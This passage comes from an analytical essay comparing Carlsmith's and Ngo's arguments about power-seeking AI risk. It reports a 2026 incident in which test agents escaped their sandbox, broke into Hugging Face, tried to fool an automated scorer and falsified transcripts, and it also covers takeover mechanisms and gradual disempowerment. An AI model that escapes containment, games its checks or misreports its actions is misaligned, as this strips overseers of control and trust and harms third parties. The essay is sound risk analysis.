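- Constrained deployment: people could run AGIs on secure hardware and allow them only certain approved actions, such as answering questions. Ngo thinks competition makes this less likely, and finds it more plausible that almost everyone will have an AGI assistant on their phone.
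- Political and economic cooperation: Ngo doesn't think people should count on much of it, since they haven't cooperated well enough to stop global warming, which is well documented and gets worse only gradually.

Ngo mentions the idea of warning shots only briefly, under cooperation, and doesn't use the term. He writes that people will find it easier to agree on how to deal with superintelligence if weaker systems misbehave in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. So he treats early misbehaviour mainly as a possible aid to cooperation, whereas Carlsmith examines at length whether it would help.

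If a frightening incident led governments to agree on a strict treaty, and the treaty worked, C4 and C5 would become less likely. But this wouldn't refute Ngo's thesis, because the thesis excludes concerted efforts of this kind. Smaller responses, such as one company delaying one product, are easier to count under N4.

### Whether people would heed the warnings

Carlsmith quotes a 2020 interview in which Garfinkel argues for the optimistic view that if AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. Presumably they would then have time to look for solutions and wouldn't go on building systems that "keep failing in this horrible, confusing way".

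Carlsmith thinks relying on this would be overoptimistic, because recognising a problem does not solve it. Some apparent solutions might change a system's visible behaviour but not its objectives. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the training may even teach it which lies those are.

Warnings may also become rarer as systems become more capable, even if the systems are no safer. A more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people would detect and stop, so it makes fewer attempts that fail. Carlsmith adds that developers might wrongly conclude that the earlier misbehaviour came from a lack of intelligence and that greater intelligence has corrected it.

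In a footnote, Carlsmith considers a worse possibility. A system may need much the same understanding to see why power is useful as to avoid getting caught. If so, the period of obvious misbehaviour could be very short or never happen. This is the most direct reply to Garfinkel, because it means that gradual progress in AI capabilities needn't produce a gradual increase in visible misbehaviour. But Carlsmith also accepts that people may get better at detecting bad behaviour.

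Finally, some developers may go ahead even when the danger is widely known, because they think the risk is lower than others do or are willing to accept more risk. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but more than 30 years later the problem was still getting worse. But harm from AI could be more immediate than harm from climate change and easier to trace, which should make it easier to hold developers responsible.

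Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks Carlsmith's estimate of the overall risk is much too low. Soares expects few high-impact warning shots because he thinks few systems will be capable enough to do something alarming but weak enough for people to stop. He also doubts that people would respond adequately to such warnings.

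How few systems qualify depends on what it takes to alarm people. If governments act only after thousands of deaths, a system capable enough to make them act may already be too capable to stop. If a break-in at one company is enough, much weaker systems could provide the warning. The pace of progress matters too. AI might pass through the range Soares has in mind in three years or in three weeks, and three weeks would leave people little time to learn from what they saw.

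### Corrective feedback loops

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Soares about how people might respond to a serious incident. After an AI system steals money or takes over some infrastructure, people might recall products, pass laws, sign international agreements and change their safety standards. He calls these corrective feedback loops. A frightening enough failure could lead to measures that had seemed out of the question, such as a worldwide ban on certain automated systems.

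He gives several precedents. Nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, though he thinks this plausibly did more harm than good. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. People have also held back from cloning humans, mainly for ethical rather than technical reasons. He suggests in a footnote that chemical weapons may be another case, since his impression is that armies used them less in combat in the Second World War than in the First.

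These examples show that people can give up a technology even when some of them have strong reasons to want it. But an advanced AI might try to look safe to inspectors, which a nuclear reactor doesn't do, and human cloning has never offered economic or military advantages like those expected from advanced AI. The precedents are therefore better evidence that people can respond to a danger they can see than that they will see the danger from AI in time.

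Carlsmith thinks such responses could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but he gives several ways they could fail. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from each failure, possibly because AI systems do more and more of the work of developing better AI systems. Rapid improvement would also cause general upheaval and turn a lead of a few months into a much larger advantage in ability.

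Safety methods might also cost so much that careful companies can't keep up with careless ones. Carlsmith points out that the same costs would handicap people who use safe AI systems to defend themselves against unsafe ones.

Some misaligned systems might behave well after deployment and seek power only after other systems have weakened human institutions. Correcting the systems that misbehave first would then lead people to underestimate how many are left. Carlsmith concludes that an adequate response probably has to address at least one of the underlying causes, which are the difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to use these systems, and the number of people who can take the risk.

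### How warnings change the later probabilities

Since warnings affect both C4 and C5, it is easy to count them twice. A made-up example shows how to avoid this. Assume that C1 to C3 are true, and that there is an 80% chance of warning shots before any high-impact failure. With warnings, C4 has a probability of 0.6, because people might respond well enough to prevent it. Without them, its probability is 0.85. The overall probability of C4 is then

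0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.48 + 0.17 = 0.65.

This happens to be the figure Carlsmith gives C4, although he doesn't break it down in this way.

Now suppose that C4 has come true. Of the 0.65, 0.48 comes from futures with warnings, so the probability that there were warnings is

0.48 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.74.

Given C4, the probability of warnings falls from 0.8 to 0.74, because C4 is more likely in futures without warnings. C5 is conditional on C4, so estimates of C5 should use 0.74. The 0.8 figure includes futures in which the warnings worked and the trillion dollars of damage never happened, which C5 excludes.

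By itself, this makes little difference. If C5 has a probability of 0.35 after warnings and 0.55 without them, the right figure gives an overall probability of about 0.40 for C5, and the wrong one gives 0.39. The bigger mistake is to imagine the wrong kind of future with warnings. Suppose that in half of the futures with warnings, companies and governments take them seriously, and C4 has a probability of only 0.35. In the other half they don't, and its probability is 0.85. The average is still 0.6. But if there were warnings and C4 came true anyway, the chance that people had taken them seriously is

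(0.5 × 0.35) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

Someone who judges C5 by imagining competent governments that learn from every accident is therefore imagining a future in which C4 probably wouldn't have happened. Carlsmith allows that the world might respond effectively after C4, but in most futures where C4 happens, the world would already have failed to respond adequately to smaller warnings. It could still correct course, because a trillion dollars of damage might persuade people whom a small break-in did not.

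The same reasoning applies to N4, which Ngo judges on the assumption that people have already built AIs that are much more intelligent than humans and have misaligned goals. In those futures, earlier warnings, if there were any, didn't stop people from building them.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account the following month in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

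OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and unable to contact each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They also got onto the internet, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where agents obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code.

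Many of the agents were working on tasks that seem to have been impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended this. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

The two reports differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to get the right answers within hours of setting up the message board. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", not by stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't included this check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they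 already had.

### Whether it was a warning shot

Carlsmith's definition requires the agents' behaviour to be misaligned and not just incompetent. Their behaviour was certainly competent, and METR found that they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

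OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and traces it partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was using, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model involved. This fits Carlsmith's account of how a search for systems that score well can find systems with objectives nobody intended.

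The agents' power-seeking is less obvious, because they apparently wanted Hugging Face's systems only for information about a test. Carlsmith's definition, however, includes gaining power as a means to something else, and the agents actively acquired credentials, internet access and control of other people's computers. The incident is in one respect a better example of instrumental convergence than the hide-and-seek game, because the agents wrote down why they wanted the access.

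METR's finding about motive makes the incident more worrying as a warning, because a way of fooling the scorer would help with every task, whereas a stolen answer helps with only one. It would also make the test useless for judging the agents. However, METR saw the agents try to deceive only the automated scorer, not people, and neither report describes a plan to gain lasting power over humans.

The agents' aims were also small. They needed only a passing score, but many pursued it by almost any means, and Ngo once used that trait to distinguish large-scale goals from ordinary ones. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to use the message board. This is some evidence that training can produce systems that ignore the context of a modest goal. But OpenAI was deliberately testing these agents at the limit of their abilities, and one group of agents is weak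 evidence of how common such goals will be.

People did notice and correct the behaviour, although OpenAI wasn't the first to do so. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. Agents had continued to compromise parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after losing access to Hugging Face.

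The incident therefore fits the definition fairly well. The agents gained influence outside the test, which also makes the incident an unintentional deployment rather than the safe, contained kind of warning shot that Carlsmith hoped researchers would provoke. Neither report describes harm close to the trillion dollars that C4 requires.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and tools that come with ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. This supports Carlsmith's view that developers can often make a system practically PS-aligned by controlling its circumstances. But it also implies that the tendency remained and depended on those circumstances,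 which are harder to control if agents can find their own way out of a test.

### Earlier signs that OpenAI missed

The agents had misbehaved before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's own timeline gives the details.

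In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw part of this around the same time. A month later, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to agents using a shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

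On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. It took the service offline, closed the routes the agents had used and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found a different way to leave each other messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood that the message board existed or how significant it was.

The repair resembles the superficial solutions Carlsmith warned about, since it removed one way of misbehaving but not the agents' tendency to look for others. The episode also counts somewhat against Garfinkel's argument, because the trouble grew over two months and some people noticed it, yet a worse incident still followed. However, part of the failure was that information didn't reach the right people inside one company, which should be much easier to fix than alignment. OpenAI says its new monitoring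 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs.

Evidence that more capable systems will reveal less is limited. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, such as a record of one command when the agent had run another. METR found only small tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed subtler examples. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that agents altered the transcripts it was examining, unless the two organizations mean different records.

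The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. METR could read their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, and often found explicit plans to trick the scorer. In Ngo's terms, these systems were fairly transparent. People might learn much less from a similar attack if the agents kept their plans out of this text.

The incident wasn't unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had recorded 44 incidents involving the leading companies' agents. Some agents had defied their users' wishes, some had escaped from tests and others had falsified their results. METR wanted companies to track such cases systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Companies still decide how much access to give. OpenAI set the dates that METR's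 investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note in the text, but admits it worries that companies might stop inviting investigators if it made such investigations too burdensome for them.

### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI repaired the service the agents had exploited and now also plans to monitor its models' reasoning wherever they have access to tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It also plans to test for misalignment in models it never intends to release.

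The plan also includes discouraging misaligned behaviour more consistently during training. As in Carlsmith's example about lying, this could teach models to avoid only the misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors detect. The danger is smaller if OpenAI keeps some of its checks out of training. METR notes that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, which may be one reason the agents wrote so openly about cheating.

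Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that by 18 August OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

The problem came back within a month. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a block on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI was willing to stop valuable work, but two months of repairs hadn't been enough to keep its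 agents within their limits.

Amodei had called for a broader response on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. It was the easiest to adopt because a company can admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, which is the cooperation problem Ngo describes.

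On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It is therefore not one of the laws or international agreements that Carlsmith lists among the possible results of a serious incident. It may help if the auditors publish what they find, because customers and governments could then act on it. It is least useful against Carlsmith's third worry, because a company that cares less about safety can decline to sign the accord or ignore it after signing.

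The decisions to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and to delay Anthropic's next model are stronger evidence of restraint than a voluntary accord. OpenAI's decision also clearly shows warnings changing what people deploy, which counts against C4. The implications of these decisions for C5 are less clear, because nobody has yet had to correct systems causing damage on anything like the scale of C4.

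## Disempowerment and existential catastrophe

N4 goes from misaligned agents to control of humanity's future in one step. Carlsmith takes three: serious harm (C4), permanent disempowerment (C5) and existential catastrophe (C6). He doesn't need to separate them, and in an appendix he combines them into a single premise that deployed misaligned systems "will disempower humans at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". This premise is close to N4, but adds the value judgment that the outcome is an existential catastrophe.

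### What the extra stages let a reader deny

A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and somewhat more than the $770 billion Carlsmith gives for the Chernobyl accident. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Harm on the scale of C4 could therefore be terrible without coming close to ending human control. The trillion is also a total, so two hundred incidents that cost $5 billion each would reach it.

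The comparison with past disasters understates the danger from AI systems that seek power, because they would be working against the people who wanted to stop them. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking systems would therefore give people more reason to fear worse to come than a hurricane does.

Someone can accept C4 but deny C5, for example by expecting AI systems to rob banks and seize power stations for several years before people get them under control. In Ngo's argument, this person and someone who expects no trouble from AI at all both have to reject N4, even though they would want very different things from a government.

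However, C4 doesn't guarantee a period in which people can recover. Carlsmith offers the trillion dollars only as an example of high impact, and power-seeking that permanently disempowered nearly everyone would have a high impact by any measure. C5 therefore implies C4. If AI systems took over in a single night, both premises would come true that night.

C5 also differs from N4 in some unusual cases. Suppose an AI system killed everyone and then broke down because nobody was left to maintain it. Humanity would have lost its power permanently, as C5 requires, but no AI would control the future, so N4 would be false if read literally. Or suppose AI systems ruled for fifty years before people overthrew them. C5 would be false because the loss wasn't permanent. N4 doesn't specify how long the control must last, though "humanity's future" suggests longer than fifty years.

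Humans might also keep part of their power. Carlsmith imagines a misaligned system that has made so many copies of itself that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every computer. People might prefer to compromise with the system. C5 would then be false, and whether N4 was true would depend on how large a share of power counts as control. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and plenty of time to get it.

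### How AI systems might take power

Carlsmith lists more ways for AI systems to gain power than Ngo does, describes them more concretely, and notes a limit to most of them.

| Ngo's means | Related mechanisms in Carlsmith's list | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence | Improving its own abilities, hacking, persuading people | Improvement may require computing power, data and slow experiments; cyber defences will improve too |
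| Technology | Developing weapons, computer hardware and manufacturing methods | Research may require laboratories, workers and time, and is hard to hide |
| Coordination | Sharing information between copies; cooperating with other AI systems against humans | Misaligned systems may also compete with each other |
| Not named separately | Acquiring money, computing power, human labour and automated factories | Other people want these too; a chip factory costs billions of dollars |

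Carlsmith includes the limits partly to show that seeking power is far from enough to get it. He stresses that success depends on the system's abilities and on its opposition, which will probably have AI of its own. He also warns against assuming that a "better than human" system can do anything physically possible.

He thinks AI systems might have some unusual advantages in an open war. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters an enemy whose location is known, but a system spread across the world's computers may have no known location. AI systems would also be unharmed by a virus that kills people. Humans would have advantages too, mainly that they built the world's infrastructure for their own use.

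C5 doesn't require a war, since a system could gain most of its power by selling goods and services. Carlsmith also points out that a misaligned system might be unwilling to use some of the methods on the list. Its developers might have successfully trained it never to hurt anyone but failed to stop it from acquiring money and influence.

Carlsmith's longer list makes C5 easier to argue about than N4. A sceptic can say that factories will still depend on human workers, or that banks will notice the missing money, and then ask how the takeover would work without those steps. Ngo's three means are harder to rebut and harder to test because they are more general. Carlsmith's list is probably not complete, though, since he calls the discussion speculative and expects any real case to involve things that people in 2021 were badly placed to anticipate.

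### One AI or many, quickly or slowly

Carlsmith uses "take-off" for the transition from AI somewhat more advanced than that of 2021 to AI that is much more capable and dangerous. He distinguishes five dramatic forms it could take:

- Fast take-off: the transition takes very little time.
- Discontinuous take-off: it happens much faster than earlier trends would have suggested.
- Concentrated take-off: it leaves one group, or one AI system, far ahead of everybody else.
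- Intelligence explosion: AI speeds up the development of better AI, and this feedback leads to explosive growth for a while.
- Recursive self-improvement: one AI system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again.

Any of these could happen without the others. For example, progress could be very fast but still follow earlier trends and keep several companies level with each other. Carlsmith thinks each form could affect the danger, but he assumes none of them.

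He can do without them because C5 is about what humans lose and leaves open who gains it. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and driving most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. The world could reach that point over decades, with hundreds of AI systems competing fiercely with one another.

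Carlsmith's premises allow for AI systems rapidly seizing control but don't depend on it, which critics sometimes miss. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, lists him among writers who describe this happening.

Ngo's argument doesn't depend on speed either. In the "Control" section of *AGI safety from first principles*, he considers two kinds of takeover. In the first, described by writers such as Bostrom, a single AGI seizes control through technological breakthroughs. In the second, described by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, many AGIs gain influence within existing companies and institutions. Speed matters most in the first, because the single AGI has to stay ahead of its rivals long enough to use its advantage.

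Carlsmith cites the same story, from the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), as an example of a catastrophe caused by many uncoordinated systems. In the story, developers select AI systems that perform well, and influence-seeking systems perform well in order to gain influence. After deployment, these systems provide useful services and give sensible advice. Now and then one fails badly, perhaps by stealing a company's money, but nobody can tell how widespread the problem is. Eventually society relies on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave well.

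This story gives some reason to doubt that C4 is a separate stage. Christiano suggests that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. The first trillion dollars of damage might then occur during the same collapse that makes C5 true. He adds that there might be no visible collapse. Military leaders could give an order and find that the automated army ignores it, and that the systems they would use to respond ignore them too.

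### Losing control to systems that don't seek power

The first part of *What failure looks like* describes a slower decline, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is good at achieving measurable goals, so it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, or to make an investor richer on paper than to give them real control over anything. As AI takes over more decisions, society increasingly pursues the measurable substitutes. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and advisers make investors feel that they have changed the world when they haven't. People patch the worst problems until the system becomes too complicated to understand, and human intentions gradually stop having much effect on what happens.

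Ngo places this scenario outside the second-species argument. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he groups it with harmful structural changes, such as AI making cyberattacks easier to carry out than to stop, or concentrating economic power in fewer hands. He wasn't inclined to give such arguments much credence until people had explored them further. Carlsmith likewise leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking. So both accept Christiano's second story and leave out most or all of his first.

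The two stories are hard to keep apart, however. Christiano writes that there isn't a clean line between a system whose measurable target has stopped being a good substitute and a system that was never pursuing the target. A summary of the discussion that followed his post has a section headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. If an AI system plans the cover-up in the example of the police force that hides its failures, and does so to stop people from replacing it, it is misleading humans and resisting oversight, both of which are on Carlsmith's list of examples of power-seeking. That part of the whimper then belongs under C4. It fits Ngo's argument less well, because a system whose only goal is to reduce this month's complaints doesn't have the large-scale goals N2 requires.

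A cleaner test needs AI systems that do what people ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how humans could lose control to such systems. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Companies therefore need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People also exert deliberate control by voting and choosing what to buy, but much of their influence comes from being needed, and they have never seen what happens when they aren't needed.

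AI could make people unnecessary in all of these roles. A company that has humans check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Attempts to solve the problem in one area can make it worse in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will depend on a state that no longer needs their labor or taxes.

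"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can pay more for land and energy. Either outcome can come about gradually and without a plot, even while "each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

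If that happened, nearly all humans might permanently lose power even though N3, C3 and C4 were all false. A dollar threshold wouldn't help detect relative disempowerment either, because the economy would be growing. There would also be no obvious moment to react, whereas an AI break-in at a company gives somebody a reason to investigate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, and as the work of many agents without a single defining event.

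How likely this is depends on what people could do with many obedient AI systems. They could ask those systems to warn them when they were losing influence and to help them organise against it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch holds a related view, that safety work should focus on interactions among many people and many AI systems. Carlsmith disagrees and writes that he would feel substantially better if people knew how to align AI with its designers' intentions, but he doesn't argue the point. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this kind of optimism that those who hold back will lose out to those who don't. This is a serious reply for companies but a weaker one for voters, who could change the rules for every company at once if they did so while governments still had to listen to them.

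The oil states are only suggestive evidence. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of oil wealth, probably in part because it was a democracy before it had that wealth. That may be encouraging for countries that reach the age of AI with strong institutions, although Norway still needs its people for almost everything else. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies another weak point in the gradual accounts, which assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose their influence. If institutions decayed badly enough, they might no longer be able to supply the power stations and chip factories that AI needs. This objection has more force against scenarios in which society breaks down than against relative disempowerment, in which everything seems to be working well.

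*Gradual Disempowerment* partly answers Ngo's complaint that nobody had investigated structural changes in depth. It is still mostly a theoretical argument, and it says that people first need ways to measure how much influence humans have lost. But it describes a route to the outcome in N4 and C5 that someone could find convincing even if they rejected nearly everything else in both arguments.

### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

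C6 differs in kind from C1 to C5 because two people could agree on every fact about a future in which AI systems hold all the power and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. He gives C6 a probability of 95%, although he says he hasn't thought about it very much.

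Carlsmith defends the premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe mainly by answering people who expect AI systems to create a good future anyway. Some think that all sufficiently intelligent beings will come to want the same things, because those things are right. Carlsmith finds this a bad reason for optimism. If people built an AI to lose at chess, he wouldn't expect it to realise, as it became more intelligent, that it ought to win or to reduce poverty. Intelligent agents might instead converge on cooperation because it benefits them. He finds this harder to assess, but notes that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities, and that an AI much more powerful than humans might gain little from being nice to them. He also allows that AI systems might be happy, or share some human values.

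Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be the right thing to do, and he doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI. But he wants people to choose this deliberately, once they understand what is at stake, rather than have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of. This is a good reason to avoid disempowerment, but it doesn't by itself establish C6, because people can be forced into a future that is nearly as good as the one they would have chosen.

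Ngo's argument ends with loss of control in N4 and has no separate premise matching C6, but N3 partly covers it. AIs with goals that are undesirable by human standards will presumably steer the future towards something undesirable if they control it. Carlsmith can't rely on this, because a system that is misaligned in his sense could defy its designers and still want something good. He therefore needs a separate premise that the result is bad.

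Suppose a company builds an AI system to run hospitals, and the system comes to care about everyone's welfare. It decides that it could save more lives by running governments as well, and takes them over against its designers' wishes. It ends poverty, cures most diseases and rules kindly forever. C5 is true because people have permanently lost power to a system that sought it in ways nobody intended. A reader who cares only about welfare could deny both N3 and C6, while one who thinks self-government is an essential part of a good future could accept both.

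An intermediate position also shows that N3 is weaker than C6. Someone might regret the loss of self-government, and so call the outcome undesirable, but think life under the system far too good to count as a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues would disagree. They call even comfortable relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen.

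The definition of existential catastrophe also causes a problem here. Carlsmith takes his from Toby Ord, who suggests that humanity's potential might be the value of the best future still open to it. The hospital system could hand back power at any time, so in one sense the best future is still open. But if the system never will, that seems a poor reason to say that nothing has been lost. Carlsmith raises this kind of problem in a footnote and leaves it unresolved. His word "realistically" helps, because a future the system will never allow isn't a realistic one.

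Disempowerment is harder to classify as an existential catastrophe if AI systems kill all humans, or leave them a small reserve, and then fill the galaxy with conscious successors who love, discover things and enjoy their lives. Most people would call the killing a monstrous crime, but it is less clear that the whole future would be worth only a small fraction of what humans could have made of it. Ord says that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, so the successors' lives might count towards the potential that is lost according to C6.

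The answer under N3 is less definite because human standards conflict. Some people care about conscious lives regardless of who lives them, while others care especially about human survival. Ngo doesn't specify whose standards apply. He also judges the outcome by what humans want, so a reader who thinks those wants favor our own species too much could accept N3 and N4 without regarding the result as bad.

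The judgment would be very different if the successors felt nothing. Bostrom uses the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a civilisation that keeps growing after it has lost consciousness. From outside, it might look exactly like the happy one. Carlsmith says people now have very little idea how to identify which AI systems deserve moral concern, so even those who agree that only conscious lives matter might be unable to tell whether C6 is true.

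## Comparing the probabilities

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is the product of six credences, or degrees of belief, one for each premise. Ngo only ranked his premises by how confident he was in them, and that ranking is consistent with almost any overall probability.

### Carlsmith's credences and Ngo's ranking

Each of Carlsmith's credences assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them.

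| Premise | Credence | Product so far | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: feasibility | 65% | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| C2: incentives | 80% | 52% | Planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful |
| C3: difficulty of alignment | 40% | 21% | Safe systems may be fairly easy to build, and unsafe ones may look unsafe |
| C4: high-impact power-seeking | 65% | 14% | People may heed early failures, and the systems may be too limited to do so much damage |
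| C5: disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars of damage is still far from total loss of control |
| C6: catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

In his report, he doesn't argue for the first figure. It comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He gives C4 a fairly high credence because it assumes C2 and C3, and if those are true, people are probably already building misaligned systems that some of them are tempted to use.

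Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had doubts about the whole exercise because the argument describes a very specific future, and such visions are usually wrong. He was also concerned that the people he talks to most about AI risk mostly worry about it.

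In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his total to more than 10%. The note gives no new credences for the separate premises, but if the others stayed the same, even complete certainty about C1 and C2 would raise the product only to 9.9%. He had therefore probably become more confident in at least one later premise, unless he was also counting scenarios that the six premises leave out.

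Ngo was most confident in N1, then N4, then N3, then N2. A reader of *AGI safety from first principles* wrote this out in symbols, where the bar means "given":

P(N1) ≥ P(N4 | N1, N2, N3) ≥ P(N3 | N1, N2) ≥ P(N2 | N1)

Ngo could be confident in N4 and still think that AIs probably won't take control, because his confidence in N4 is conditional on superintelligent AIs with large-scale, misaligned goals already existing. The probability that all four premises are true can't be higher than his probability for N2, but it could be much lower. His ranking fits probabilities for N1 to N4 of 70%, 30%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to about 4%, but it also fits 95%, 80%, 85% and 90%, which multiply to about 58%.

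Ngo comes closest to a number in a footnote to his conclusion. He warns against claiming that AI safety should be a priority even if the probability of catastrophe is much less than 1%. He writes that most safety researchers think it is much higher, and that if it really were so low, there would probably be some basic confusion in the arguments to clear up first. This suggests that he didn't think the risk was negligible, but it doesn't show whether he would have said 5% or 50%.

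### An attempted translation

The simplest way to compare the two arguments is to group Carlsmith's premises into pairs and match each pair with the part of Ngo's argument it most resembles.

| Carlsmith | Probability | Ngo |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 | N1 and N2 |
| C3 and C4 | 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26 | N3 |
| C5 and C6 | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 | N4 |

On this reading, Carlsmith most doubts that AI systems will be misaligned and do enormous damage. He is more confident that such damage would end in catastrophe, just as Ngo is more confident in N4 than in N3.

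Carlsmith and Ngo seem to differ about the first row. The probability that N1 and N2 are both true can't be higher than the probability of N2 given N1, which Ngo ranks lowest. So the pair Carlsmith thinks most likely corresponds to the pair Ngo thinks least likely. Carlsmith's doubts seem to be mostly about what happens once people can build the systems and want to, while Ngo's greatest doubt is about what goals the systems will have.

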